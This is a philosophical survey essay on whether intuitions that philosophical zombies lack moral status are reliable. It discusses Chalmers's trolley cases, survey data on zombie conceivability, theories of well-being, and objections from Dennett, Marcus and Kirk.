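# Whether intuitions about philosophical zombies are reliable guides to moral status

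## Zombies, moral status and what a reliable intuition would require

In philosophy, a zombie is an imagined duplicate of a human being that has no conscious experience. It talks, holds down a job and snatches its hand off a hot stove, but it feels no pain, and its neighbours would never notice anything odd. Philosophers devised zombies to argue about whether consciousness is physical, and they still mostly use them for that. In ethics, many people judge that a zombie would matter less than a person, or would not matter at all, and some philosophers take that judgement as evidence that a being has to be conscious to matter morally. It is hard to settle whether the judgement supports that conclusion, partly because the people who make it may not all be thinking about the same creature.

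Consciousness here means phenomenal consciousness, or experience. A creature has it if there is something it is like to be that creature, and a mental state has it if there is something it is like to be in that state, as with tasting coffee or having a headache. Access consciousness, by contrast, is the availability of information for reasoning, reporting and controlling action. A zombie that works the way we do has full access consciousness, so it can say that its head aches and take an aspirin.

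In *Sentience and Moral Status*, the philosopher David Chalmers says that a being has moral status if it matters in moral decisions for its own sake. A cup can matter because somebody would miss it, but nobody owes the cup anything. On the usual view, dogs and humans matter for their own sake. A being has full moral status if it matters as much as ordinary humans do and in the same way, and partial moral status if it matters for its own sake to a lesser degree.

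The consciousness requirement is the claim that only beings capable of experience have moral status. Because it requires only the capacity for experience, a person in dreamless sleep can still have moral status. Chalmers is sympathetic to the requirement but does not find it obvious. Someone can accept it and still deny that every conscious creature matters. The philosopher Declan Smithies, for instance, has pressed the case of a blob on the ocean floor that has occasional experiences of brightness and nothing more. Levy (2024), in *Consciousness Ain't All That*, reports that most philosophers take consciousness to underlie moral considerability or at least to contribute a great deal to it, and he argues for taking seriously a rival view on which functional properties play that role.

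The zombie verdict is the intuitive judgement that a zombie has no moral status, or much less than a conscious human. It is intuitive in that people make it because it seems right when they consider the case, not because they derive it from a theory.

### Which duplicate?

A physical duplicate matches a human molecule for molecule. A functional duplicate has inner states organised in the same way, with the same causes and effects, but may be made of a different material. In one much-discussed example, a population of tiny people replaces the brain, and each person uses a phone to do the signalling work of a single neuron. A behavioural duplicate only has to act like a human, so its internal workings can be anything, even a giant table of stored responses. Chalmers allows the moral argument to use any of these duplicates or, failing that, the non-conscious system most like an ordinary human.

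The choice matters because of functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its causes, its effects and its links to other states. For a functionalist, pain is the state that bodily damage tends to cause and that causes wincing, complaint and a wish for it to stop. Anything with a state in that role is in pain. If functionalism is true, a functional duplicate of a conscious human is also conscious, so functional zombies are impossible. Physical zombies are impossible too, because a physical duplicate shares our functional organisation. Behavioural zombies are still possible, because something could behave like a human while working quite differently inside, for example by looking up responses stored in a table.

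### The moral argument

The argument from the zombie verdict to the consciousness requirement is short:

1. A zombie has no moral status.
2. A zombie differs from a human only in lacking experience.
3. So moral status requires experience.

The premises alone do not establish the conclusion, because they cover only the difference that experience makes between a human and a zombie, while the conclusion covers every possible being. Chalmers fills this gap by choosing the zombie as his example, since it is as much like a conscious creature as a non-conscious thing can be. It has, or seems to have, intelligence, plans, friendships and a career. If all of these together do not give a zombie moral status without experience, then having fewer of them presumably does not give it to a simpler non-conscious being either. The same reasoning also works in reverse, since trees have partial moral status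 on one common view of environmental value, and Chalmers concedes that if a tree can have it, a zombie presumably can too.

People also hold the opening premise in stronger and weaker forms. If zombies have no moral status, the argument supports the whole consciousness requirement. If they merely have much less than humans, it shows only that full moral status requires experience, and zombies may keep some partial status. Chalmers's trolley cases, which set zombies against conscious victims, test which version people believe. Chalmers thinks there is a strong intuitive case that consciousness matters a great deal and a somewhat weaker one for the requirement. He allows that one could reasonably hold that partial, and perhaps even full, moral status is possible without consciousness.

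The premise that a zombie differs from us only in lacking experience is safest for a physical duplicate, which by definition is physically identical to us. It is plainly false for a behavioural duplicate, which may also lack thought. For example, someone who doesn't mind the destruction of a system that looks up its responses in a table may feel that way because the system does not think. Physical zombies therefore give the cleanest comparison, though they are the hardest to believe in. Behavioural zombies are easy to believe in, but we can learn little from intuitions about them about whether experience matters morally.

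Even a comparison with the physical zombie may not isolate the moral importance of experience. Some philosophers hold that only a conscious being can have desires or knowledge. If so, a zombie lacks these as well as experience, and our verdict on its moral status might depend on the missing desires, with experience mattering only because desires require it.

### The other zombie argument

Zombies are probably most familiar to readers from an argument against physicalism, the view that everything about us, including consciousness, is physical. In its simplest form, the argument is that zombies are conceivable, whatever is conceivable is possible, and so zombies are possible. If they are possible, physicalism looks false. An image from the philosopher Saul Kripke, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zombies* entry, helps explain the last step. God creates the whole physical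 universe, and the question is whether God must then do anything more to create consciousness. A physicalist has to answer no. If the answer is yes, a God who stopped early would have made a world of zombies.

In 1931, before zombies had their philosophical name, G. F. Stout described a world in which human bodies build bridges, write books and argue about materialism while nobody experiences any of it. He was attacking the theory that consciousness has no effects on the physical world, and he presented this world as an incredible consequence of it. Robert Kirk used zombies to argue against physicalism in 1974. According to *Zombies on the web*, an annotated list of links, philosophers hardly discussed zombies explicitly for a long time afterwards, though they wrote quite a lot about functional zombies under the label "absent qualia". Chalmers revived the argument in a 1996 book.

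On the usual definition, something is conceivable only if reflection alone, however careful, cannot rule it out. Failing to notice anything wrong with an idea is therefore not enough. A pupil who knows what a circle is may see nothing wrong with the suggestion that its circumference divided by its diameter is a ratio of whole numbers, even though this has been proved false. Chalmers also describes a stronger, positive sense of conceivability, which Fischer and Sytsma turn into a test in *Zombie Intuitions*. The thinker tries to imagine a coherent situation, supposes that it is actual, and asks whether the description being tested would then be true.

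"Possible" here means possible at all, regardless of the laws of nature. Hardly anyone thinks a zombie could exist in our world. Even dualists, who hold that consciousness is something beyond the physical, can agree that the laws of nature tie experience to brains like ours. The dispute is about whether there could have been a world in which brains like ours existed without experience.

A posteriori physicalists accept that zombies are conceivable but deny that they are possible. Water is the usual comparison. Nobody could have worked out by reflection alone that water is H₂O, so reflection does not rule out water without hydrogen. But water is H₂O, so water without hydrogen is impossible. These physicalists think that experience is likewise physical, although nobody could work that out by reflection alone.

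The moral argument and the argument against physicalism both use zombies but have little else in common. The argument against physicalism requires a physical duplicate, because many physicalists accept that a merely functional or behavioural duplicate might lack experience. It also requires that zombies be possible, but it doesn't require any view about how to treat them. The moral argument depends on such a view, and a functional or behavioural duplicate is enough for it. Accepting the moral argument does not obviously commit anyone to a position on physicalism. An a posteriori physicalist can judge that a zombie would not matter morally while holding that zombies are impossible, and a dualist who thinks they are possible can also think they should have rights.

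### What philosophers say about conceivability

*What do philosophers believe?* (Bourget and Chalmers 2014) reports a survey from late 2009 in which 931 of 1,972 faculty members at 99 leading departments, most of them in English-speaking countries, answered thirty questions. One, a "pet question" from Chalmers's own research area, was whether zombies are inconceivable, conceivable but not metaphysically possible, or metaphysically possible. About 59% chose one of the two answers on which zombies are conceivable, and 16% chose "inconceivable". When the survey ran again in autumn 2020 with a much wider pool, the figures were nearly the same, at 61% and 16%.

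| Answer | 2009 (931 respondents) | 2020, wider pool (1,785 respondents) | 2020, departments comparable to 2009 (648 respondents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconceivable | 16.0% | 16.4% | 13.1% |
| Conceivable but not possible | 35.6% | 36.5% | 36.9% |
| Metaphysically possible | 23.3% | 24.4% | 19.9% |
| Other | 25.1% | 22.5% | 30.1% |

The outer columns are fairer to compare over time because both count people who skipped the question as "other", while the middle column excludes them. In every column, the largest group gave the answer that fits a posteriori physicalism.

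I would not lean on these numbers very hard.

The survey question gave only a label and didn't specify which kind of duplicate respondents should have in mind. Fischer and Sytsma point out that it is unclear how many of the 2009 respondents, if any, had tried the imaginative test before answering. Specialists in the philosophy of mind were somewhat less inclined than their colleagues to call zombies possible. The question covered only conceivability and possibility, so philosophers could give any answer and still hold any view about whether a zombie would matter morally.

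### Three conditions on the verdict

Someone who argues from intuitions about zombies compares two beings that differ only in conscious experience and checks whether the moral judgement changes. The result is good evidence only if three conditions are met.

An intuition about a zombie's moral status can be reliable only if the description of a zombie is coherent. If the description contains a contradiction, nothing could fit it, just as nothing could be the largest prime number, and the intuition has no value as evidence. Coherence is a weaker requirement than possibility. An a posteriori physicalist who thinks zombies are impossible can still grant that the description makes sense.

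The person judging has to imagine the case as stipulated, which is hard. The zombie weeps at funerals, apologises for its behaviour the night before, and may well publish papers on the problem of consciousness. Anyone who pictures a blank-eyed automaton is judging a different creature. Fischer and Sytsma give a reason to worry that people do this. Readers automatically fill out descriptions from stereotypes within a fraction of a second, and the word "zombie" calls up rotting bodies and lifeless faces, which readers then have to set aside to apply the philosopher's definition.

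Finally, the judgement has to respond to the zombie's lack of experience. A reader could imagine a coherent zombie in full physical detail and still deny that it matters morally for some other reason, such as assuming that it doesn't want anything or finding it creepy. One way to test for this is to keep the zombie without experience while varying what it is trying to do with its life and who depends on it. If the verdict softens, it was partly a response to something other than the missing experience. The judgement can also fail less obviously, by being circular. A reader who already accepts that moral status requires consciousness can simply apply that requirement to the zombie, and her verdict then gives the requirement no additional support. Levy complains that many accounts of why consciousness matters morally rely on question-begging arguments.

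When imagination or responsiveness fails, critics have the basis for a debunking explanation, which explains why people would hold a judgement whether or not it were true. Such an explanation removes one reason for thinking that zombies don't matter morally, but it doesn't prove that they do.

The main objections to the zombie verdict concern different conditions for a reliable intuition. Functionalists, and others who find a contradiction in the idea of a zombie, deny that the case is coherent. The objection that the case is underdescribed concerns imagination, because readers must make up what the zombie thinks and wants if the description omits it. Daniel Dennett's charge that people who claim to conceive of zombies have not imagined them thoroughly enough bears on both coherence and imagination. Critics who appeal to the zombie's preferences and agency also begin with what readers fail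 to imagine, but they question the verdict's responsiveness, because they expect it to weaken once readers fully consider the zombie's projects.

Illusionists raise a different doubt about responsiveness. They hold that experience has no irreducibly subjective properties and that introspection misleads us into thinking it does. If they are right, a reader who imagines a zombie may be subtracting something that no human ever had.

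A verdict about the moral status of zombies could be wrong even if the case is coherent, we imagine it accurately, and we are responding to the absence of experience. A racist who compares two people alike in everything but skin colour can meet the same conditions, with skin colour as the feature he responds to, and his verdict is still worthless. Defenders of the zombie verdict therefore need a reason to think that experience, unlike skin colour, should affect moral judgement.

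## The case for trusting the verdict that zombies do not matter

In *Reality+*, a 2022 book about virtual worlds, Chalmers defends the verdict that zombies do not matter by asking whom we would save in an emergency, and then looks for a reason why experience should make such a difference. He asks the reader to imagine driving a runaway trolley that will kill one conscious human unless the driver switches to a track where it will kill five zombies. In his informal polls, most people said to switch, and only a small minority thought that zombies count for as much as humans.

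*Sentience and Moral Status* places this case between a milder one and a more extreme one. In each, the driver has to ignore any good the zombies might do for others.

| Who is at risk | What saving the conscious being suggests | What the other answer suggests | Chalmers's own judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One human or one zombie | Consciousness counts for something | If the choices seem equally good, consciousness adds nothing to what the two have in common | Save the human (strong) |
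| One human or five zombies | Zombies lack full moral status | Zombies may have full moral status | Save the human (reasonably strong, but weaker) |
| One chicken or a planet of zombies | Zombies have no moral status | Zombies have at least partial moral status | Quite unclear |

The cases set very different limits on how much a zombie's life could count. Suppose that lives add up and a human life counts as 1. Anyone who saves one human over one zombie must think that a zombie counts for less than 1, and anyone who saves one human over five zombies must think that it counts for less than a fifth. If a chicken counts for a thousandth of a human, anyone who saves it over a planet of eight billion zombies must think that a zombie counts for less than one eight-trillionth. It would be odd to believe in a moral status that small, so the chicken case effectively tests whether zombies have any status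 at all. Someone who saves the chicken could resist that conclusion by denying that lives add up, much as some people deny that any number of headaches could outweigh a death.

Only the chicken case bears directly on the full consciousness requirement, and Chalmers has no clear judgement about it. In practice he would kill the chicken, partly because he might be wrong about zombies.

The easier cases may also be weaker evidence about moral status than they seem, because a choice about whom to save depends partly on how much each victim stands to lose. Someone could rescue one child rather than five people with a day left to live and still think the five have equal moral status. Chalmers allows that a human's prospects of joy could tip a one-to-one choice against a Vulcan, whose moral status he considers roughly equal to ours. By the same reasoning, a driver could save one human over one zombie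 and still give both full status. The five-to-one judgement is harder to explain this way, because the human would have to stand to lose more than five times as much as each zombie does.

In *Affective Consciousness and Moral Status*, Smithies shares the five-to-one judgement and offers an explanation for people's hesitation over the chicken that would preserve the consciousness requirement. He says it would be monstrous to destroy a rainforest or a great painting for convenience, although neither has moral status. They matter because conscious beings value them, and a planet of zombies might matter for the same reason. This is a reasonable explanation of the hesitation, but only if people forget the instruction to ignore the zombies' value to others.

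In 80,000 Hours' *David Chalmers on the nature and ethics of consciousness*, the host Robert Wiblin worried that other considerations distort people's intuitions about killing zombies. For example, killing human-like beings might encourage a culture of violence or provoke those beings to retaliate. Both considerations favour sparing the zombies, so people who sacrifice five of them anyway must be fairly strongly inclined to do so. However, Wiblin also suspected that people who hear the word "zombie" picture an object with no inner life, which would make the zombies easier to kill. Chalmers agreed that such intuitions are hard to separate and said he wouldn't want anyone to take his remarks too seriously as a positive view.

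### Something close to a human

The trolley cases, like the moral argument, require only a non-conscious being as close to a human as possible. Chalmers suggests zombies made of silicon for readers who find a physical duplicate too hard to picture. This flexibility is a good reply to people who think the idea of a zombie is contradictory. Nearly everyone accepts that some things are not conscious and that some of these resemble humans more than others do. Even a functionalist can consider a behavioural duplicate, such as a machine that looks up stored responses, so she can understand and answer the trolley cases.

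But we learn less about experience from her answer than from a dualist's. Suppose consciousness is the brain sharing information widely enough that memory, planning and speech can all use it at once. The nearest non-conscious being then lacks this sharing, and may also be worse than us at planning or knowing its own mind. A driver who sacrifices five such beings could be responding to their missing abilities, so Levy's appeal to functional properties would explain her choice equally well.

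Even if the step from zombies to simpler non-conscious beings works whatever the reason for the verdict, consciousness might be required for moral status without being what matters. Lee (2025), in *Consciousness Makes Things Matter*, points out that most or all of the things that improve a life require atoms, yet nobody thinks that being made of atoms is ethically significant. To show that experience itself matters, we would need a comparison in which little else changes, and a functionalist cannot make that comparison if consciousness plays a large role in how the mind functions.

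In polls on the trolley cases, as in the survey on conceivability, respondents may also have different zombies in mind. A dualist may imagine an exact physical copy while a functionalist imagines the machine with the stored responses, and both would count as agreeing that the zombies should die.

### Why a zombie's life might not matter to it

Kriegel, in *The Value of Consciousness to the One Who Has It*, imagines a zombie version of himself that goes to the office, prepares its classes and submits papers to journals. He thinks that its life might be useful or even inspiring to its students, but that nothing could make that life better or worse for the zombie. He doesn't even think that the life has a value of zero. If someone's good and bad experiences exactly cancel out, her life has zero value for her, whereas there is no answer to how well a zombie's life is going for the zombie. A zombie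 that exercises fares better than one that lives on fast food, he grants, but only in the sense in which a corkscrew fares badly when it rusts behind the fridge. (He and Charles Siewert also ask whether we would agree to become zombies ourselves, which is a separate kind of case because it concerns what we would lose.)

Chalmers likewise suggests that zombies have no moral status because they have no well-being. Hedonists can easily explain why well-being would require consciousness, since they hold that only states such as pleasure and pain make a life go better or worse, and a zombie feels neither. But Chalmers rejects hedonism because he thinks two people can have the same experiences and yet differ in well-being, for example if one of them is deceived. If knowledge, friendship or satisfied desires can improve a life in their own right, it isn't obvious why they can't improve a zombie's.

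Chalmers's own explanation, which he calls speculative, is that things such as friendship have value only for a being to whom things can be meaningful, and that only conscious beings are like that. The value of a friendship may go beyond the experience of it, but without experience there is nobody for it to be valuable to. He adds an optional explanation in terms of acquaintance, the direct awareness we have of a lemon's taste when we bite into it, as opposed to knowing facts about lemons. A conscious being is acquainted with at least something, in its own mind or outside it, so things can be something to it. Chalmers thinks things have to be something to us before they can be valuable to us.

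The appeal to meaning is attractive, but it is hard to spell out without assuming the verdict. In one sense, things obviously do mean something to a zombie. It keeps its late mother's letters and would run into a burning house to save them. A defender of the verdict has to say that this isn't genuine meaning, and if the only reason is that the zombie feels nothing, the explanation just repeats the verdict in other words. The same goes for the remark in *Reality+* that nothing can be good or bad for such a creature "from its own perspective". A zombie has a perspective in every sense that doesn't require experience. Smithies, who agrees with Chalmers about zombies, makes much the same complaint about the book. To say without further argument that only conscious beings can have well-being, he writes, is "tantamount to endorsing sentientism without explaining it". (Sentientism here is another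 name for the consciousness requirement.)

Acquaintance does a little better, because philosophers have reasons to believe in it that come from the theory of knowledge, not from zombies. But it isn't clear how it helps. On a desire-satisfaction theory, which Chalmers takes seriously, a mother can be better off because her son is thriving abroad, even if she never hears about it. She is acquainted with the taste of her coffee and the ache in her knee, but not with his success. Why should that acquaintance allow her son's success to benefit her, when a zombie mother who wants the same thing just as steadily gets nothing from it?

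Smithies explains the verdict using a case from the philosopher Warren Quinn, in which a man is disposed to turn on any radio he sees, though not to hear music or news or for any other purpose. Smithies argues that turning on radios does this man no good, because merely being driven to do something gives nobody a reason to do it. The man lacks any feeling of attraction to what he does. A zombie also has drives without feelings, so nothing is good for it either. We can judge the radio case without having any view about zombies, so it could give the verdict independent support.

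This explanation is open to dispute. Chalmers thinks the man wants the radios on and has at least some reason to turn them on. A zombie also seems much less like a puppet than the man does, since it turns on the radio to find out whether its train is late. Smithies could answer that the zombie's chain of purposes has to end in something it is simply driven to pursue. But the explanation also denies moral status to Vulcans, which Chalmers finds much harder to accept than denying it to zombies.

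Kriegel examines several other explanations and finds serious difficulties in all of them. On one, achievements and friendships make a life better only if someone experiences them. He credits the main objection to the philosopher Gwen Bradford. If enjoying writing a great play improves a life more than equally enjoying writing spam, something about the play must be valuable, and it is mysterious why this should do nothing for a zombie playwright. An analogy from Lee makes the mystery less troubling. An object's weight depends on its mass, but an object has mass without weight if no gravitational force acts on it. Similarly, a zombie's desires could be satisfied without benefiting the zombie. The analogy shows that the position is consistent, but we still need a reason to think that consciousness plays the role of gravity.

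Lee prefers to treat the link between consciousness and well-being as basic in a theory of welfare, and he supports it by how well it fits with our other beliefs. It sounds absurd to ask whether a houseplant has a life worth living or whether you are doing better than McDonald's, and most of us think that the dead no longer have a level of well-being. These judgements don't depend on intuitions about zombies, so they give the link some separate support. But houseplants and corpses also lack desires and thoughts, so someone who bases well-being on desire can explain the same judgements. Lee also speculates that a being must be a subject in some more basic sense before things can go well or badly for it. Many people will find that right, but the word "subject" raises the same difficulty as "meaningful".

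A defender can reply that the verdict doesn't need an explanation. We can be sure that torture is wrong while disagreeing about why, and Kriegel, Smithies and Chalmers agree about zombies despite holding different theories of well-being. Kriegel thinks that accepting that a zombie's life can go well or badly for it would be even worse than living with the difficulties of explaining why it can't. This reply has some merit, but in the one trolley case that tests the whole requirement, Chalmers doesn't have the kind of firm judgement we have about torture.

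A successful explanation of why zombies have no well-being would show that they lack moral status only if nothing can have moral status without well-being. Lee calls that claim controversial and relies only on its converse, that anything with well-being has moral status. In *Once More, Without Feeling*, Mogensen (2025) argues that autonomy can give a being moral standing even if nothing is good or bad for it. Mogensen notes that autonomy requires consciousness on some plausible views, so zombies may lack autonomy too, but a defender of the verdict would have to argue for one of those views.

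### The charge of prejudice

A confident verdict can still reflect prejudice, as a racist's verdicts about trolley cases can. The philosopher Shelly Kagan makes a related point against Peter Singer, who holds that equal interests matter equally and so rejects speciesism, the view that human interests matter more than the equal interests of other animals. Kagan argues that Singer counts only the interests of sentient beings, and that if this isn't mere prejudice, then speciesism isn't either.

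Lee (2022), in *Speciesism and Sentientism*, thinks that the comparison between the two fails. An octopus clearly has interests, so people who give its pain less weight than an equal human pain violate Singer's principle of equal consideration of interests. But there is no non-conscious thing that nearly everyone agrees has interests, and only a minority think that plants or corporations do. For each thing that might benefit a non-conscious being, such as knowledge or friendship, some philosopher has argued that only conscious beings can have it. A driver who sacrifices the zombies may therefore believe that they have no interests to weigh, in which case she isn't giving equal interests unequal weight. For Lee, consciousness matters morally because it makes a being capable of having interests.

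A critic could compare this driver to someone who believes that only humans have interests. Lee answers that such a person has to deny that animals can be harmed, which almost nobody will believe. The driver only has to deny that non-conscious things can be harmed, and plenty of people already agree with her.

This answers the charge of prejudice well, but it gives us little reason to think that the zombie verdict is true. Lee acknowledges that he has not shown that the consciousness requirement is true, and what nearly everyone accepts can be wrong. In a society where most people doubted that animals could be harmed, animals would not clearly have interests, and speciesists could defend themselves in the same way. Lee's examples of non-conscious things are plants and corporations, which are very unlike us, so our reluctance to credit them with interests is little evidence about a being with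 a career and a family.

### What Chalmers concedes

In the book, Chalmers says without qualification that we may treat a thing as an object if it has no capacity for consciousness and never will. He is more guarded in *Sentience and Moral Status*, where he grants that a zombie can arguably be intelligent, rational and capable of agency, and that these features arguably confer moral status by themselves. He is also willing, for the sake of argument, to let zombies have desires that involve no feeling. In a conscious creature, such desires strike him as enough for moral status. He doesn't have the same intuition about a zombie, but he describes his views on zombies as unsettled and is open to their having some moral status. So he has not ruled out the view, which he calls reasonable, that partial and perhaps even full moral status is possible without consciousness.

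The concessions also affect his explanation of why consciousness matters. Chalmers allows that forests and zombies might have a partial sort of well-being that means nothing to the being that has it. Consciousness would then be necessary only for well-being that is meaningful to its subject. Someone who thinks zombies have moral status can accept that.

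## The objection that zombies are incoherent or underdescribed

The case for the zombie verdict assumes that a reader can imagine a human being without experience but with everything else unchanged. Functionalists deny that anyone can imagine this. They hold that pain is whatever inner state has the right causes and effects, so it is contradictory to describe a creature as having such a state but not being in pain.

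Critics of zombies need arguments that don't presuppose functionalism. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, presupposing it begs the question against people who find zombies conceivable. Even if functionalism is true, the description of a zombie is contradictory only if the functional definition gives the meaning of "pain", just as being unmarried is part of the meaning of "bachelor". Balog (1999), in *Conceivability, Possibility and the Mind-Body Problem*, accepts that such a definition would make zombies inconceivable, but finds it implausible. She says that when she thinks she is in pain, she isn't thinking about how she is behaving.

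### What people leave out when they imagine a zombie

Dennett (1995) argues in *The Unimagined Preposterousness of Zombies* that philosophers who claim to conceive of zombies always underestimate the task and end up imagining something that violates their own definition. He was responding to an essay by Todd Moody and a commentary on it by Thomas Polger and Owen Flanagan, who thought it highly unlikely that Moody's zombies would develop words for mental states. Dennett answers that if zombies behave exactly as we do, they must be just as likely as we were to develop such words. That is right for physical duplicates with a history like ours, since the same physical causes would have been present, but it is less clear for a merely behavioural duplicate, which might have learned to talk about feelings by copying people who have them.

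In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), Dennett introduced the "zimbo", a zombie that can monitor its own states and form beliefs about its beliefs. He thinks that any zombie that behaves like us must be a zimbo, because we could ask it what answering the last question was like, and then what it was like to think about that. To avoid assuming that zombies really have beliefs, he marks the verbs with a small "z", so that a zimbo "thinks-z" that it is conscious and "thinks-z" that it suffers pains. According to believers in zombies, it is wrong about this, though neither it nor we could ever find out.

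Dennett's argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. A zombie behaves exactly as we do, including when it talks about pain and consciousness.
2. So it has the self-monitoring on which this behaviour depends in us, which makes it a zimbo.
3. So for every human belief, even a belief about feelings, a zimbo has a counterpart that does the same work.
4. The self-monitoring and its effects account for everything that people point to when they say what a zombie lacks.
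5. So either zimboes are conscious after all, and the idea of a zombie contradicts itself, or "consciousness" refers to something with no connection to anything familiar.

To support the fourth claim, Dennett gives an account of pain. In a simple animal, a damage sensor can trigger withdrawal directly, but in humans other aims can override that response, as when a cook holds on to a hot dish to save the dinner. This conflict has many effects, such as complaints, thoughts about how awful it is, a desire for revenge and memories of how the pain felt. Polger and Flanagan had asked for an explanation of the feelings themselves, not just of the alarm system. Dennett replies that these effects are what they were asking about, and that zimboes have all of them but luna moths don't. He thinks philosophers notice a real difference between moths and zimboes and mistake it for a difference between zimboes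 and us.

Dennett says he has tested one version of this mistake on his students, the idea that zombies would pull their hands off hot stoves but wouldn't be upset by memories of pain or the prospect of more. That might be true of a very simple zombie, but a zimbo would dread the dentist as much as anyone. Dennett therefore suggests that anyone who thinks she has found a difference between zombies and conscious beings should check that it doesn't also separate simple zombies from zimboes. The check is just as useful in ethics. A creature that pulls its hand away and never thinks about it again might well matter less than a person, but philosophers aren't asking about that kind of creature.

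One weak point in the argument is the inference from behaviour to self-monitoring. In an exchange with Dennett in *The New York Review of Books*, Galen Strawson quotes the definition in Dennett's 1991 book, on which a zombie need only be behaviourally indistinguishable from a normal human. Such a zombie needn't be a zimbo (a zombie that monitors its own states), since a machine that looks up stored responses could pass the same interview without monitoring anything. The inference holds only for zombies that are functional or physical duplicates of humans.

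The other weak point is the account of pain. Someone can grant that a zimbo complains about its toothache and remembers it bitterly, and still ask whether the toothache hurt. Dennett thinks no real question remains, but he admits he can't prove this a priori. He relies largely on having found a mistake of this sort in every defence of zombies he has seen.

The philosopher Eric Marcus has a different explanation of why zombies seem easy to imagine. He thinks people confuse imagining a creature that lacks consciousness with imagining a creature without also imagining its consciousness. Someone who pictures a neighbour mowing the lawn probably doesn't picture how the grass smells to the neighbour, but that isn't the same as picturing a neighbour who smells nothing. Marcus argues that to imagine a creature that lacks consciousness, we would have to imagine its point of view, which a zombie doesn't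 have.

Woodling (2014), in *Imagining Zombies*, replies that this argument relies on an overly restrictive principle about imagination. Torin Alter made the same complaint in 2007, though Woodling thinks Alter identified the wrong principle. People do seem able to suppose something is absent without imagining its absence from any point of view. Otherwise it would be hard to imagine a house with nobody in it. But Marcus could still be right about what many people do when asked to imagine a zombie, even if he is wrong that nobody can do better.

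### Health and crushed hopes

Polger and Flanagan (1995) ask why consciousness was added if systems just like us could exist without it. Dennett responds with the same question about health. If someone claimed that an unhealthy body could in principle do anything a healthy one can, including pole vaulting and swimming the English Channel, we could ask what health is for. This seems mysterious only if health is an extra ingredient that we could remove while leaving every bodily function and power intact. Anyone who thinks she can imagine removing it must be picturing some sort of health module. Dennett thinks people who imagine zombies make the same mistake about consciousness.

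The comparison with health shows that we can say "remove this and leave the rest" without describing anything coherent, but it does not show that consciousness is like health. We already agree that being healthy is a matter of the body working well, so a doctor who finds that everything works perfectly need not also ask whether the patient is healthy. There is no such agreement that feeling pain is a matter of how the mind works, so someone who doubts functionalism will think the comparison fails for consciousness.

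Dennett's most direct challenge to the zombie verdict comes near the end of *Consciousness Explained*. He imagines a reader asking why it should matter if a creature can't satisfy its unconscious desires. He asks in return why it would matter more if the desires were conscious, and why a "zombie's" crushed hopes should "matter less than a conscious person's crushed hopes". Dennett himself puts "zombie's" in quotation marks, which fits his view that nothing could have all our hopes and lack consciousness.

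Dennett thinks that we suffer when circumstances blight our hopes, plans and projects, not because we are in some indescribable and intrinsically awful state. He says that explaining suffering by an intrinsic "horribility" is as hopeless as explaining amusement by an intrinsic hilarity. How much a creature can suffer therefore depends on how rich and finely discriminating its desires and expectations are. On this view, horses and dogs can suffer a good deal, apes, elephants and dolphins can apparently suffer more, and a zombie with ordinary human hopes could suffer as much as we do.

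Dennett thinks that only differences we can investigate could matter morally. He cites experiments by the animal-welfare researcher Marian Stamp Dawkins. Her hens preferred a cage with litter to scratch in to one with a wire floor, even if the litter cage was so small that they could hardly turn round. But when they had to jump or push through a plastic curtain to change cages, they made the effort for food and hardly ever for litter. Zombie hens would have behaved exactly the same way. Dennett would see nothing further to ask about them, while a defender of the zombie verdict would say that the experiments left open whether the hens mattered.

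Dennett complains that people say consciousness is what matters and then describe it in a way that prevents anyone from seeing why. The complaint is fair against defenders who explain the zombie verdict only by repeating it. But a difference can matter even if nobody can detect it, as when a friend betrays you and leaves no trace. Dennett also ties suffering to thwarted life plans, which fits disappointment better than toothache. A newborn with colic has no life plans, yet hardly anyone doubts that it suffers. Dennett could say that the baby wants the pain to stop, but it seems to want this because of how the pain feels.

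If Dennett is right that zombies are incoherent, a supposed zombie's crushed hopes belong to a conscious being, and of course they matter. If zombies are coherent, the charge of incoherence fails and we still have to decide whether hopes matter without experience.

### Kirk's pictures on the soles of the feet

Robert Kirk, who used zombies against physicalism in 1974, later turned against them. Kirk, in *Zapping the Zombies*, notes that many people think critics like Dennett put too much weight on behaviour and too little on what happens inside. His own argument begins with a picture of human beings that has four parts:

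1. Every physical effect has a physical cause.
2. Humans have special non-physical properties, which make it the case that there is something it is like to be us.
3. Physical processes in the body cause these properties, but the properties have no physical effects, so removing them wouldn't disturb the physical world.
4. A human being consists of a working body and these properties, and nothing else.

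Kirk calls the properties "e-qualia", short for epiphenomenal qualia. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, and something is epiphenomenal if it is a by-product with no effects. Kirk argues that if zombies are conceivable, this picture must be conceivable too. A zombie's body does everything ours does, through physical causes alone, so whatever we have and the zombie lacks must apparently be non-physical and make no difference to what the body does. But he argues that the picture is incoherent, and so zombies aren't conceivable.

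Kirk argues that the picture is incoherent by considering what people do with their experiences. They compare the taste of one wine with another, attend to an itch or think about a smell. These activities involve storing and retrieving information, which means that some changes must cause others. E-qualia can't store or retrieve information, because they have no physical effects and can't affect one another either, since physical events already cause every one of them. The body therefore has to do the comparing and attending, which leaves unexplained what makes its activity about e-qualia.

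Kirk imagines a zombie twin called Zob. Through an odd change in the laws of nature, the processes in Zob's brain that handle vision start producing moving coloured pictures on the soles of his feet. The pictures match those processes so well that Kirk, if he could see them, would recognise them as an accurate record of his own visual experience. Zob never notices the pictures, and nobody would say that he is thinking about them or is aware of them in any way, even though his brain causes them and they match its activity.

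Now suppose that Zob acquires e-qualia instead. Like the pictures, they are caused by his brain and mirror what it is doing. If anything, he is further removed from them, since he could look at his feet. Kirk finds no relevant difference between the two cases and concludes that, on this view, we would have no more access to our own experiences than Zob has to the soles of his feet.

One could resist the argument by denying that zombies commit anyone to the picture of experiences as having no effects. Kirk mostly assumes this link in the article and only sketches a defense of it. Some dualists think that pain makes us pull our hands away, and so that physical causes don't explain everything we do. Kirk says they must still accept that a world where experiences have no effects is conceivable, but they could reply that properties with no effects wouldn't be experiences.

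Russellian monism offers another reply. It holds that physics describes how matter is structured and disposed to behave, but not the inner nature that underlies this, and that experience belongs to or arises from that inner nature. A zombie could then share our structure but lack our inner nature. Experience wouldn't be without effects, because it would be connected to whatever makes matter behave as it does. However, such a zombie might not be a full physical duplicate, since some people would count the inner nature of matter as physical.

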